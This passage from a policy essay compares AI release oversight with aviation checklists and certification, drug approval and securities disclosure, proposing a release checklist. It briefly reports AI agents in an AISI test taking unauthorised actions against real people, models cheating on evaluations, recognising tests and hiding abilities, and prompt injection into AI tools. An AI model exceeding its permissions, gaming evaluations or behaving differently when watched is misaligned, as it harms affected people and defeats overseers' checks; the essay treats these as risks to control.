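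0.01 × [*s* + (1 − *s*) × 0.1]

| Second check | Chance of at least one omission in 12 steps |
|---|---|
| None | 11.4 per cent |
| Catches 90 per cent, with no shared mistakes | 1.2 per cent |
| Catches 90 per cent, except for the one-fifth of misses that both people share | 3.3 per cent |
| Catches 90 per cent, except for the half of misses that both people share | 6.4 per cent |
| Catches 35 per cent | 7.5 per cent |

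The last row uses the rate at which crews in Dismukes and Berman's study caught errors in operating the aircraft itself. That rate suggests that 90 per cent is optimistic for a routine check.

Shared mistakes are common because people who work together expect to see the same thing. On one hot day, two pilots agreed that their heavy aircraft needed a flap setting of 5. Both then prepared for the usual setting of 1 and confirmed it during the checklist. One of them noticed the mistake halfway down the runway. In 2005, the crew of a Helios Airways Boeing 737 prepared for their flight and went through two checklists without noticing that the cabin pressure control was on manual. They lost consciousness as the aircraft climbed, and all 121 people on board died.

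An AI developer has the same problem if two reviewers rely on one summary of the test results, because an error in the summary will mislead both. The second reviewer should look at the original records. A second copy of the same AI model may add little as a reviewer, since the copies are likely to miss the same errors.

### A release checklist for a frontier model

In a 2026 incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), some AI agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access during 122 test runs with seven models, but had not told them what they were prohibited from doing there, according to Out-Law, a legal news service. A checklist item could have prompted staff to write the missing instructions, although an agent might still have ignored them.

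A list can also include checks that a plan was carried out as written. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the simulated network in its December test of OpenAI's models had passed a review of its security design. But such a review can't show whether engineers have set up a network as planned. Somebody has to compare the accounts the model can actually use with those in the plan.

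A developer could use the following list at three pause points:

| When | Step | Evidence to read out | Who answers | Who can stop the release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 1. The version under test is the one for release | Matching digital fingerprints of the weights and settings | Release engineer | Head of evaluations |
| Before testing | 2. The test environment matches its design | Every account and connection the model can reach, compared with the plan | Test engineer | Head of security |
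| Before testing | 3. The model has clear limits on what it may do | The instructions; a failed attempt to reach a blocked site | Evaluation lead | Head of security |
| Before the release decision | 4. Testers gave the model enough computing time and suitable tools | Scores at several computing budgets, showing whether they are still rising | Evaluation lead | Independent evaluator |
| Before the release decision | 5. Staff looked for cheating and for signs that the model recognised the test | Number of records read, cases found and corrected scores | Someone who did not run the test | Independent evaluator |
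| Before the release decision | 6. The safeguards match the model's hazard level | The level; results of the latest attempts to break the safeguards | Safeguards lead | Head of safety |
| Before the release decision | 7. Every serious finding has a fix or a written reason for accepting it | The findings, with names and dates | Product lead | Independent evaluator |
| Before access opens | 8. The safeguards work in the live product | Results of dangerous test requests sent the way a customer would send them | Safeguards engineer | Head of safety |
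| Before access opens | 9. Only approved people and systems can reach the weights | The current access list; an alarm set off by a trial copy | Security engineer | Head of security |
| Before access opens | 10. Staff can withdraw the model quickly | Time taken in the latest drill; the name of the person on duty | Operations engineer | Head of operations |

Someone outside the product team would read out each step. The person answering would give the evidence, because people can easily say "done" without checking, just as pilots can say "set" without checking. If the developer changed the model after testing, the team would start again at step 1. Steps 8 to 10 would offer little protection once a developer had published a model's weights.

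Steps 4 and 5 cover errors that are easy to overlook in good results. AISI found that agents' measured abilities changed when they were allowed more computing power, so a low score may only reflect a low compute limit. It also found cheating in all its cyber evaluations. A model that finds the answer key may appear more capable than it is, and one that recognises a test may behave more safely than usual.

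Software could check some of these items, such as the fingerprints in step 1. Boeing removed items from the 757's checklist when the aircraft's computer could warn about them, and one airline's checklist for the ground phase had 13 items while another's had 50. But the failed warnings at Detroit and Madrid are a reason to have people still check the most important items.

A regulator should not treat a completed list as proof that anyone used it properly, as Ontario's experience with surgical checklists shows. It could observe some releases or ask for the original records behind a few answers. It could also plant a harmless error, such as an extra account in a test network, and see whether the team finds it.

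### Existing checklists for AI tests

Two checklists from 2025 cover parts of this work in more detail. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist, by Yuxuan Zhu and colleagues, helps people who build or use tests of AI agents check whether an agent can pass a task only if it has the ability being tested, and whether the scoring recognises a real success. In one popular benchmark, an agent that did nothing passed 38 per cent of the airline customer-service tasks, because some of the requests were impossible and the scoring counted an empty reply as correct. When the researchers applied their checklist to a cybersecurity benchmark, they reduced the overestimate of agents' performance by 33 per cent.

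STREAM is a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations. Tegan McCaslin and colleagues wrote it in consultation with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. Developers using it explain what a test measured, how they ran it and how the result affected their decisions. It comes with a three-page template. Readers can use the standard to check whether a system card leaves out something important, such as how human experts scored on the same questions.

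Both are closer to what airlines call an expanded checklist, a longer document for training and reference that pilots don't use in flight. Neither gives a named person the power to stop a release. They could supply the evidence for steps 4 and 5, but adding all their questions to the release list would make it too long to read aloud carefully.

### Safety cases and unknown dangers

A checklist covers only the steps that somebody has thought of, usually after an accident. A new model may be dangerous in a way that no earlier model was, and a team could complete every item on the list without considering that danger. A safety case, by contrast, is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The British nuclear industry introduced the idea in 1965, and it has since spread to military aircraft, railways and other fields.

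*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) sketches such an argument for a frontier model. The main claim is that the model does not lead to a catastrophe. To support this claim, the developer identifies events that could cause a catastrophe, such as the model helping someone make a biological weapon or only appearing to share its developers' goals. For each event, the developer explains what it did to reduce the risk during development, at release and afterwards, and gives evidence that those measures work.

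To keep a model from helping someone build a biological weapon, a developer might begin by removing dangerous material from the training data. Some will remain in a dataset that large, so the developer also trains the model to refuse harmful requests. Users can sometimes get around the refusals, so the developer adds further safeguards. A named person then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. A reviewer can question each step and ask what happens if it fails, which a checklist doesn't prompt anyone to do.

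Feakins and colleagues argue that most AI safety cases so far start too late, because they focus on whether tests of a finished model reveal dangerous behaviour. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and the final tests provide only part of the evidence. In one published AI example, a claim that the model posed no risk of new kinds of cyberattack rested directly on test results, with no argument linking the two. A sceptic would ask whether the tasks were hard enough and whether the testers had tried everything an attacker would.

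The criticism is persuasive, but AI developers will have to rely more on tests than an engine maker does, because they learn much of what a model can do only by trying it.

Safety cases can also become a paperwork exercise. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious design flaws, partly because the people who prepared it assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has a similar worry that developers who set out to argue that a model is safe may reason badly, and thinks they would do better to concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a good safety case requires its writers to collect evidence of risk throughout development. For this to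 work, somebody has to look for evidence against the main claim, ideally a person who would gain nothing from the release.

A developer needs both a safety case and a checklist. If the safety case assumes that a test network has no outside connection, the checklist should include a step at which someone confirms this on the day. When a test or an incident reveals a new danger, staff should record it in a hazard log, a running list of known dangers and the people responsible for each. They should then revise the safety case, and may need to add a step to the checklist and consider which existing step they can remove.

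## Certifying a model before release

A developer still decides whether its own model is safe enough to release, however good its checklist and safety case are. An aircraft manufacturer can't make that decision alone. No American airline may carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until the FAA has found that the design meets the applicable safety rules and issued a type certificate. Several proposals from 2026 would give the government a similar say over frontier models.

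### How an aircraft design wins approval

The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) sets out seven phases of aircraft certification, from the first briefing to mass production. The manufacturer describes the aircraft and applies for a certificate, and the FAA assigns a project manager and initially assesses the risks. They then agree on the certification basis, the set of rules the design must meet. If the aircraft has a feature that the existing rules don't cover, the FAA writes special conditions for it. The basis for a large airliner normally stays fixed for five years after the application, so engineers know which rules to design for.

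Next, the manufacturer drafts certification plans describing how it will show compliance with each rule, whether by test, calculation, inspection or simulation. The FAA checks that each method is sound. Agreeing on the methods in advance makes it harder for the manufacturer to pick whichever test its finished aircraft can pass.

The company then builds prototypes, and FAA inspectors confirm that they match the design so that test results will apply to it. Ground and flight tests follow. The manufacturer bears the burden of proof throughout. Under a federal rule reproduced by CustomsMobile, a website that tracks regulations, the applicant must show compliance with every requirement, submit the evidence and sign a statement that it has complied. The FAA then issues the type certificate. A separate production certificate covers the factory's ability to build every aircraft to the approved design.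 The whole process usually takes five to nine years for a new type.

A manufacturer that later makes a major change to the design needs a supplemental or amended certificate, according to the FAA's *Original Design Approval Process*. If the change is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate almost everything again, the manufacturer must apply for a new certificate. Amending an old certificate is much quicker, which gives companies a reason to present a new aircraft as a version of an old one.

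American passenger airlines went from February 2009 to January 2025 without a crash that killed more than one person. Certification contributed to this record, but nobody can say how much, because pilot training, air traffic control and accident investigation also improved.

### Matching probability to severity

No aircraft is free of faults, so the FAA limits how often each kind of failure may happen. The worse the effect, the rarer the failure must be. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives these limits for large aircraft:

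| Severity | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the crew | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

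The last figure comes from dividing an overall accident target by the number of possible failures. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that the goal is less than one accident per 10 million flight hours from failures of the aircraft's systems. If a typical large aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could each cause a fatal accident, each must occur less than once per billion flight hours. At that limit, a fleet of 1,000 airliners that each fly 3,000 hours a year would suffer any given failure about once in 333 years.

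The FAA treats the calculations as a supplement to engineering judgment because the underlying estimates are uncertain. Engineers must also assume that any single part can fail during a flight, however unlikely that is, and show that the failure would not be catastrophic. One of the most important judgments is how severe a failure would be, which the manufacturer decides before calculating anything. If it chooses too low a severity category, the aircraft may meet every limit and still be dangerous.

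### What went wrong with the 737 MAX

The FAA doesn't have the staff to check every detail of an airliner, so it authorises employees of the manufacturer to make many of the findings on its behalf. At Boeing, about 1,500 people worked under this arrangement, and an FAA office of about 45 supervised them. In 2017 the agency certified the 737 MAX as an amendment to a certificate from 1967.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which tended to push its nose up in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose back down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. In the original design, MCAS acted only when two different kinds of sensor both showed an extreme manoeuvre, and it could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016, during flight testing, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, dropped one of the two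 conditions and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. A single faulty sensor could now make MCAS push the nose down repeatedly, close to the ground.

Boeing had rated an unwanted activation as major in normal flight and never as catastrophic, because it assumed pilots would recognise and correct the problem within about four seconds. A catastrophic rating would have ruled out relying on one sensor. The NTSB later found that Boeing's simulator tests had not reproduced the confusing alarms that a failed sensor would trigger. According to a 2020 report by the House transportation committee, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and judged the result catastrophic.

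The Transportation Department's inspector general found that some FAA flight-test staff knew about the more powerful version of MCAS, but key certification engineers and the group that set pilot training did not. Boeing had asked that group to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and admitted in a 2021 settlement that two of its technical pilots had deceived the group. By late 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the project's 91 certification plans to Boeing. In a company survey that year, 39 per cent of respondents who did work on the FAA's behalf said they felt undue pressure.

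A Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed in October 2018. The FAA reminded pilots how to stop unwanted stabiliser movement. It estimated that, without a fix, the MAX could have about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people, and the FAA then grounded the aircraft for 20 months.

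The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020 requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any safety-critical system that can act without a pilot's command. The FAA approves each manufacturer's employee who works on its behalf, and must check the assumptions about pilots' reactions before it delegates findings on a new critical feature. In its 2024 guidance, the FAA carries out part of the Act by asking for clearer documentation of failures and how quickly pilots respond to them.

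In February 2024 an expert group created by the Act reported that, even after the reforms, Boeing's organisation left room for retaliation against employees who did the FAA's work. A month earlier, a fuselage panel had blown off a MAX in flight because workers had left out four bolts, a factory error that design approval can't prevent.

An AI regulator could easily repeat the MCAS mistake. After the evaluators had finished, a developer might give the model access to new tools or loosen a filter that annoyed customers. Each change might look small to the team that made it. The regulator would need to require developers to report such changes. It would also need one team that saw the tests, the safeguards and the intended uses together.

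### What a clean set of tests can prove

Suppose testers run a model *n* times and never see the failure they are looking for. The true failure rate, *p*, may still be above zero. The chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and testers can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, any rate that would make this chance smaller than 5 per cent. The highest rate that remains possible is therefore the solution of:

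(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

A manufacturer would need three billion flight hours without a failure to support a limit of one failure per billion hours in this way. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would take about 342 years to fly that many hours.

AI developers can run tests much faster, but their models also have far more chances to fail. The following table assumes 100 million uses a day:

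| Clean test runs | Highest failure rate still possible | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 300 |
| 100 million | 3 in 100 million | 3 |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 |

The true rate may be much lower than these upper limits, but the tests alone can't show that. Even aviation's limit of one in a billion would be too lenient if a regulator applied it to each use of a model, because 100 million uses a day would produce a failure about every ten days. A rule for AI should therefore limit the failures across all uses of the model in a year, and derive the limit for each use from that.

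The formula also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Someone who wants help with a weapon will try hundreds of phrasings and post the successful one online, where others can copy it. A failure that came up once in a million ordinary conversations might then happen every time someone uses that phrasing.

### How aviation gets beyond testing

Aircraft engineers can support the one-in-a-billion limit because they know how the parts fail. Take a system with two channels, either of which can do the job, and suppose that each fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same hour is:

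10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰, or one in 10 billion

Showing that one channel is that reliable takes about 300,000 hours of testing without a failure, which 100 units on test benches could complete in about four months. Multiplying the channels' failure probabilities then gives a figure for the whole system that would otherwise take centuries of flying to establish.

The calculation fails if the two channels share a weakness. If 1 per cent of failures disable both at once, the chance of losing the whole system rises to about one in 10 million per hour, a hundred times the limit for a catastrophic failure. The FAA therefore expects designers to keep backup systems separate, so that one fault can't damage both. It also looks for safety margins, warnings and ways to limit the damage. The MAX had two of the sensors that MCAS needed, but the software used only one at a time.

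Software is harder to certify because it doesn't wear out like a pump and has no failure rate that engineers can measure on a bench. The FAA and manufacturers rely instead on development assurance, in which engineers write down what the software must do, trace each requirement to the code and check every stage of the work.

AI developers can't yet do either of these things for the model itself, because the weights don't divide into parts with known jobs and failure rates, and nobody wrote them to meet requirements that an inspector could trace. Developers add layers of protection, but they can't multiply the layers' failure rates as if the failures were independent, because an attacker looks for wording that gets past every layer.

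Some of the equipment around a model is more like an aircraft part, because engineers can inspect it and understand how it works. Examples include a network barrier, a limit on outgoing data and a switch that cuts off an agent's access. A certificate could rely heavily on such equipment for dangers like an agent's escape. The equipment would help less with dangerous advice, because the product is useful only if the model's answers reach the user.

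### The plans for AI certification

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are valuable but can kill many people if companies design them badly. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, the dangers were too unclear for testing rules, and an early law might have imposed useless paperwork while missing the real risks. Anthropic therefore supported disclosure laws. Amodei thinks Mythos's ability to find software vulnerabilities now justifies binding rules. A government agency or government-authorised private bodies could do the testing.

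Anthropic published a detailed framework alongside the essay. It would cover any developer that trains models using more than 10^25 operations and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The computing threshold is a tenth of the one in the three state laws, and the spending test would cover a well-funded company with few customers. Developers and outside evaluators would assess four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three.

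Under the framework's main option for blocking a model, an agency could act if a developer hadn't published the required reports, or if the evaluator lacked independence, skill, time or access. It could also act if either the developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe even with safeguards in place. The agency could then fine the developer, forbid further releases until the developer fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. To prevent abuse, Congress could give companies a quick appeal, require the agency to go to court, and bar it from acting on its own view of the risk.

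Unlike an airliner, which stays out of service until the FAA approves it, a model could go on sale under Anthropic's main option unless the agency found a violation. If the agency also couldn't act on its own view of the risk, it would be powerless against a danger that both the developer and the evaluator missed. The FAA was in that position with MCAS, except that it had the legal power to investigate on its own.

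OpenAI's plan from the same month is weaker on this point. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal testing body, would have to evaluate each frontier model before release but could not block the release. If the evaluation ran past a deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

The Trump administration chose a voluntary scheme. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered", using classified tests of their hacking ability. A model that was dangerous only because of its knowledge of biology would therefore fall outside the scheme. Under its own terms, the order cannot be used to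 create a compulsory licence. A legal commentary on Mondaq notes that the 30 days replaced an earlier plan for 90, and that developers may in practice find it hard to refuse.

In June the government went further, restricting Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asking OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* describes these actions as de facto licensing. The Office of Senator Schiff's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) criticizes the order to Anthropic for citing an undisclosed national security concern and for covering even the company's foreign employees inside the United States. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, fears that a president could use such unpublished standards to punish opponents.

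That arrangement lacks the most useful feature of aircraft certification, which is that applicants know the rules before testing begins. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests that officials keep the dangerous test questions secret but publish a threshold, based on computing power or ability, so developers can tell whether they face a review.

Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed something closer to the FAA's system in October. Under her framework, described in the committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), the National Institute of Standards and Technology would write measurable standards, and a covered model could not be released until an independent audit confirmed that it met them. Open models would have their own standards, and testing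 would continue after release. A committee aide told Roll Call (*Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026) that tests for weapons might need government specialists, while outside testers might be better at checking whether agents deceive their operators or escape. The framework has no bill text and leaves the penalties undecided. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026) argues that any federal framework is worthwhile only if it replaces the states' rules.

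A bill from two other senators, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would make the Energy Department review advanced models, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). Rozen (2026) reported in September, in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, that a federal power to block models, which is being negotiated separately, would also involve the courts. Stan adds that the negotiators were still arguing over who should run the tests.

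### Drug approval as an alternative

A drug company must persuade the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a medicine works and that its benefits outweigh its risks. After laboratory and animal tests, the company usually tries the drug on a few dozen people, then on up to several hundred, and finally on hundreds or thousands. In the larger trials, researchers randomly assign participants to get either the new drug or a placebo or existing treatment, so a difference between the groups probably comes from the drug. The FDA then reviews the data and, if persuaded, approves the drug for particular uses.

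Randomized trials suit AI in one respect. Developers can't read a model's abilities from its weights, much as doctors can't calculate a drug's effects from its chemical structure, so both have to experiment. A developer can randomly assign some novices to use a model and others to use only a search engine, then compare how far they get with a harmless task that requires skills similar to those needed to make a weapon.

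But drug trials face the same statistical limit. A trial in which none of 3,000 patients has a particular side effect can't exclude a rate of one in 1,000. The FDA accepts this because doctors can report later cases and the agency can change the label or withdraw the drug. Relying on later reports is much riskier when the first case might be an epidemic.

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell argue that copying drug approval directly would work poorly for frontier AI. A drug is a fixed substance, but it is hard to say whether the AI product to regulate is the weights, the model with its safeguards or each application that another company builds with it. Regulators know roughly what kinds of harm a drug might cause, but they don't know all the harms an AI model might cause, so they can't design a trial for each one. Unlike most drug injuries,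 harm from AI can also affect people who never used the product. Responsibility is divided among the developers, cloud companies and businesses that adapt a model.

Carpenter and Ezell don't reject approval altogether, and they expect that better tests and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could overcome some of the difficulties. Their objection about the product is the easiest to address, because a certificate can name an exact version of the model, its safeguards and its permitted tools. Their point about unknown harms is more serious and applies equally to the FAA's approach, which depends on engineers being able to list the ways an aircraft can fail.

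### Objections and replies

Speed is the most obvious problem. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) cites a tracker that put the median gap between a leading lab's frontier releases at 49 days in 2026. If certification took five years, or even one, the model would be out of use by the time it was certified. A 30-day review would take up about three-fifths of the gap, though part of it could overlap with the developer's own testing. Amended certificates, as used in aviation, would help somewhat because evaluators would not have to repeat every test after a small update. But a newly trained model is a new design, and its similarity to the previous one is weak evidence that it is safe.

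A model also faces new conditions after its release. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) cites a report by the security company CrowdStrike that attackers inserted malicious instructions into AI tools at more than 90 organisations in 2025. Testing before release could not have observed these attacks, so the certificate should be conditional on continued testing. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the federal centre's agreements with developers already provide for assessments after release.

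Models that recognise tests pose a harder problem, because running more tests of the same kind doesn't solve it. Evaluators can compare test results with records of real use, and can train a copy of the model on a dangerous task to see whether it was hiding an ability. These methods give better evidence about what a model can do than about how it would behave unsupervised. A regulator could reasonably certify that a model gives little help with building a biological weapon. It does not yet have a comparable basis for certifying that a highly capable agent would never turn against its operators, and should not issue a certificate that implies this.

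Critics also doubt that any agency could keep up. The Institute for Security and Technology noted that under OpenAI's proposed deadline, the federal centre's staffing would limit how strong the review could be. It also warned Congress not to suspend state laws before the federal tests exist, because there would then be a period with neither. But the workload looks manageable. If five developers each released a model every 49 days, an agency would receive about 37 a year, and if each review took 30 days, it would have about three under way at a time. The institute thinks that with so few developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a new private industry of assessors. The difficulty is hiring people who understand the models as well as the developers do. The FAA came to depend on Boeing's experts when it didn't have enough of its own.

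Depending on the companies' experts is one way a regulator can be captured, meaning that it comes to serve the industry it oversees. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that Amodei's plan would be called self-interested, and Karpf later made that criticism of Amodei's September essay. The institute noted that any agency that keeps revising its own standards is open to influence from the most technically skilled company. Public comment on proposed standards would reduce that influence, and government funding for new entrants' evaluations would reduce large companies' advantage in meeting the rules. Independent evaluators also matter, though they have conflicts of interest of their own. Political favouritism needs a different remedy, and Anthropic's suggestions of equal treatment and quick appeals are sensible. But Congress would go too far if it barred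 the agency from forming its own view of the risk, because a court can review that view.

Aviation regulators also have a way to approve a product whose reliability nobody can fully prove in advance. They relax limits in stages, using evidence from each stage to decide on the next. Until 1985 the FAA generally required twin-engine airliners to stay within an hour's flight of an airport, in case an engine failed. It then allowed two hours for airlines with reliable engines and good maintenance, and from 1988 it allowed three hours for those with a year's experience under the two-hour limit.

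An AI certificate could expand in the same way. It would first cover a limited group of known customers, with logs that evaluators could read and tight limits on what the model's agents could access. After a set number of monitored uses without a serious failure, the developer could apply to add customers or tools. The certificate would lapse if the developer changed the weights or removed a safeguard without telling the regulator. The model would still have to pass its tests for weapons and cyberattacks before any customer used it, because releasing it in stages would not make a catastrophic first failure acceptable. Publishing the weights would need the strictest review, since the developer could not return to an earlier stage afterwards.

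## Disclosing risks to the public

The three state laws on frontier AI rely mainly on disclosure rather than certification of models. The developer publishes what it knows about a model's dangers, and other people decide how to respond. American companies that sell shares have worked under disclosure rules since the 1930s, so researchers have had decades to study whether such rules change what companies do.

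### How securities disclosure works

The Securities Act of 1933 covers the sale of new shares to the public. The company files a registration statement with the SEC. The main part of the statement is the prospectus, which describes the business, its finances, its managers and the risks a buyer would face. SEC staff can question a draft and ask for more detail, and the sale can't go ahead until the statement takes effect.

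The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 requires companies to keep the information up to date once their shares are trading. They file an annual report and shorter interim reports, traditionally every quarter. They must also report certain events, such as bankruptcy or a change of auditor, within four business days.

After accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which made top executives personally responsible for their company's reports. The chief executive and chief financial officer must certify in each annual and quarterly report that they have read it, that they know of no materially false statement in it, and that they have checked the company's system for bringing important information to them. An officer who wilfully certifies a report knowing it to be false can face a fine of up to $5 million and 20 years in prison.

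Investors can also sue. If a registration statement contains a material falsehood, buyers don't have to prove that anyone intended to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can escape liability by showing that they investigated properly, which gives them a strong reason to do so. For statements made at other times, investors usually rely on the SEC's Rule 10b-5 and must show that the speaker meant to deceive or was reckless.

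US securities law treats silence differently from a half-truth. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors can't sue over a pure omission under Rule 10b-5(b), which bans misleading statements. By the same distinction, an AI developer might be telling a half-truth if it announced that its model had passed a safety test without mentioning four earlier failures, but not if it never mentioned the test. A disclosure rule therefore needs to list the facts that companies must report, because a ban on misleading statements doesn't require a company that stays silent to disclose anything.

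### How courts decide which facts matter

Companies can't publish everything they know, so securities law uses a test of materiality to decide which facts they must disclose. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a shareholder complained that a document asking investors to approve a takeover had left out facts about the buyer's existing control of the company. The Supreme Court held that an omitted fact is material if there is a "substantial likelihood" that a reasonable shareholder would have considered it important, meaning that it would have significantly altered the "total mix" of available information. The Court rejected a looser test that covered any fact a shareholder might find important, because managers afraid of liability might then "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information".

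Many important facts concern events that may never happen. Basic Inc. publicly denied three times that it was in merger talks, then announced a merger. Investors who had sold their shares before the announcement sued. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on both its probability and its magnitude.

Suppose a company worth $100 billion finds a fault with a 2 per cent chance of causing a $30 billion loss. The expected loss is:

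0.02 × $30 billion = $600 million

A fault with a 50 per cent chance of causing a $100 million loss has an expected cost of $50 million. A less likely fault with an expected cost of $600 million matters 12 times as much by this measure. The US Supreme Court has set no numerical cut-off for materiality, and SEC staff have warned companies not to assume that an accounting error is immaterial just because it falls below a 5 per cent threshold.

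### Evidence on mandatory disclosure

Early studies found little benefit. In *Public Regulation of the Securities Markets* (1964), the economist George Stigler compared large new share issues from the 1920s with issues from 1949 to 1955. In both periods, buyers did about a fifth worse than the market in the first year. After five years, the difference between the periods was still not statistically significant, although results varied less after the reforms. Returns are an imperfect test of disclosure, however, because investors who expect companies to mislead them pay less for new shares, so their average return could be the same with or without the law.

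In *Required Disclosure and the Stock Market* (1973), George Benston compared two groups of companies on the New York Stock Exchange. About three in five had published their sales figures before the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, and the Act required the rest to start. Benston found no sign that the new figures changed the returns or riskiness of the second group's shares. But the Act had also exposed both groups to new penalties for false statements, so he could measure only part of its effect.

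Researchers got a better comparison in 1964, when Congress extended the disclosure rules to large companies whose shares traded outside the main exchanges. Michael Greenstone, Paul Oyer and Annette Vissing-Jorgensen, in *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments* (2006), compared the most affected companies with similar listed companies that already followed the rules. Between the law's proposal and the date it took effect, the affected companies' shares gained an extra 11.5 to 22.1 per cent. They also gained about 3.5 per cent in the ten weeks around the companies' announcements that they had begun to comply. Some of the gain may have come at the expense of insiders who could no longer exploit what they knew, so it doesn't measure the benefit to society as a whole.

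The study closest to AI safety is about mines. After an explosion killed 29 miners in West Virginia in 2010, Congress required mine owners that report to the SEC to include their safety records, which the government already published online, in their financial reports. Hans Christensen and colleagues, in *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (2017), compared these owners' mines with mines whose owners didn't report to the SEC. Relative to the other mines, citations for safety violations fell by 11 per cent, injuries by 13 per cent and labour productivity by about 0.9 per cent. Share prices also reacted when companies reported the most dangerous violations, which suggests that pressure from investors played a part. Inspectors also became stricter after the explosion, and the comparison accounts for that only if they treated both groups of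 mines alike.

Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that mandated disclosure usually fails. Legislators like it because it costs the government little and seems to respect people's choices. But the people it is meant to help often don't read the documents, don't understand them or can't use them to make a better decision. When a disclosure fails, legislators tend to demand a longer one. In one extreme example, Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen tracked visits to 90 software companies' websites and found that only one or two shoppers in 1,000 opened the licence agreement (*Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, 2014).

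Ben-Shahar and Schneider are mostly concerned with ordinary people making unfamiliar choices, such as taking out a mortgage. Their criticism is weaker for company filings, because share prices can respond to a filing that only a few specialists have read. The mine study also depended on reliable numbers, since government inspectors issued the citations and every owner had to report them. AI developers choose and run most of their own safety tests, so a rule that only required them to publish the results would lack the outside inspection that made the mine data reliable.

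### What AI developers must publish

| Rules | What a large developer publishes | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | A safety framework; a transparency report with each new model | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A safety framework; a transparency report with each new model | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Illinois SB 315, not yet in force | A safety framework; a transparency report with each new model | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
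| EU AI Act and code of practice | A summary of the training data; summaries of the safety framework and model report where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | 3 per cent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Californian law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires a framework to cover ten subjects, including how the developer sets its danger thresholds, protects unreleased weights and manages the risks of internal use. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. The transparency report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Smaller frontier developers need only publish basic facts, such as a model's release date, languages and intended uses.

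In Europe, companies that sign the code give the full framework and model report to the European Commission's AI Office, and the public may see only a summary. The code is voluntary, so the fines are for breaking the Act.

Before passing their bill, California's legislators cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, dropped independent audits and removed assessments of internal use from the documents that companies must publish, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The summaries that large developers send to the state are confidential. New York similarly cut its maximum fines, originally $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

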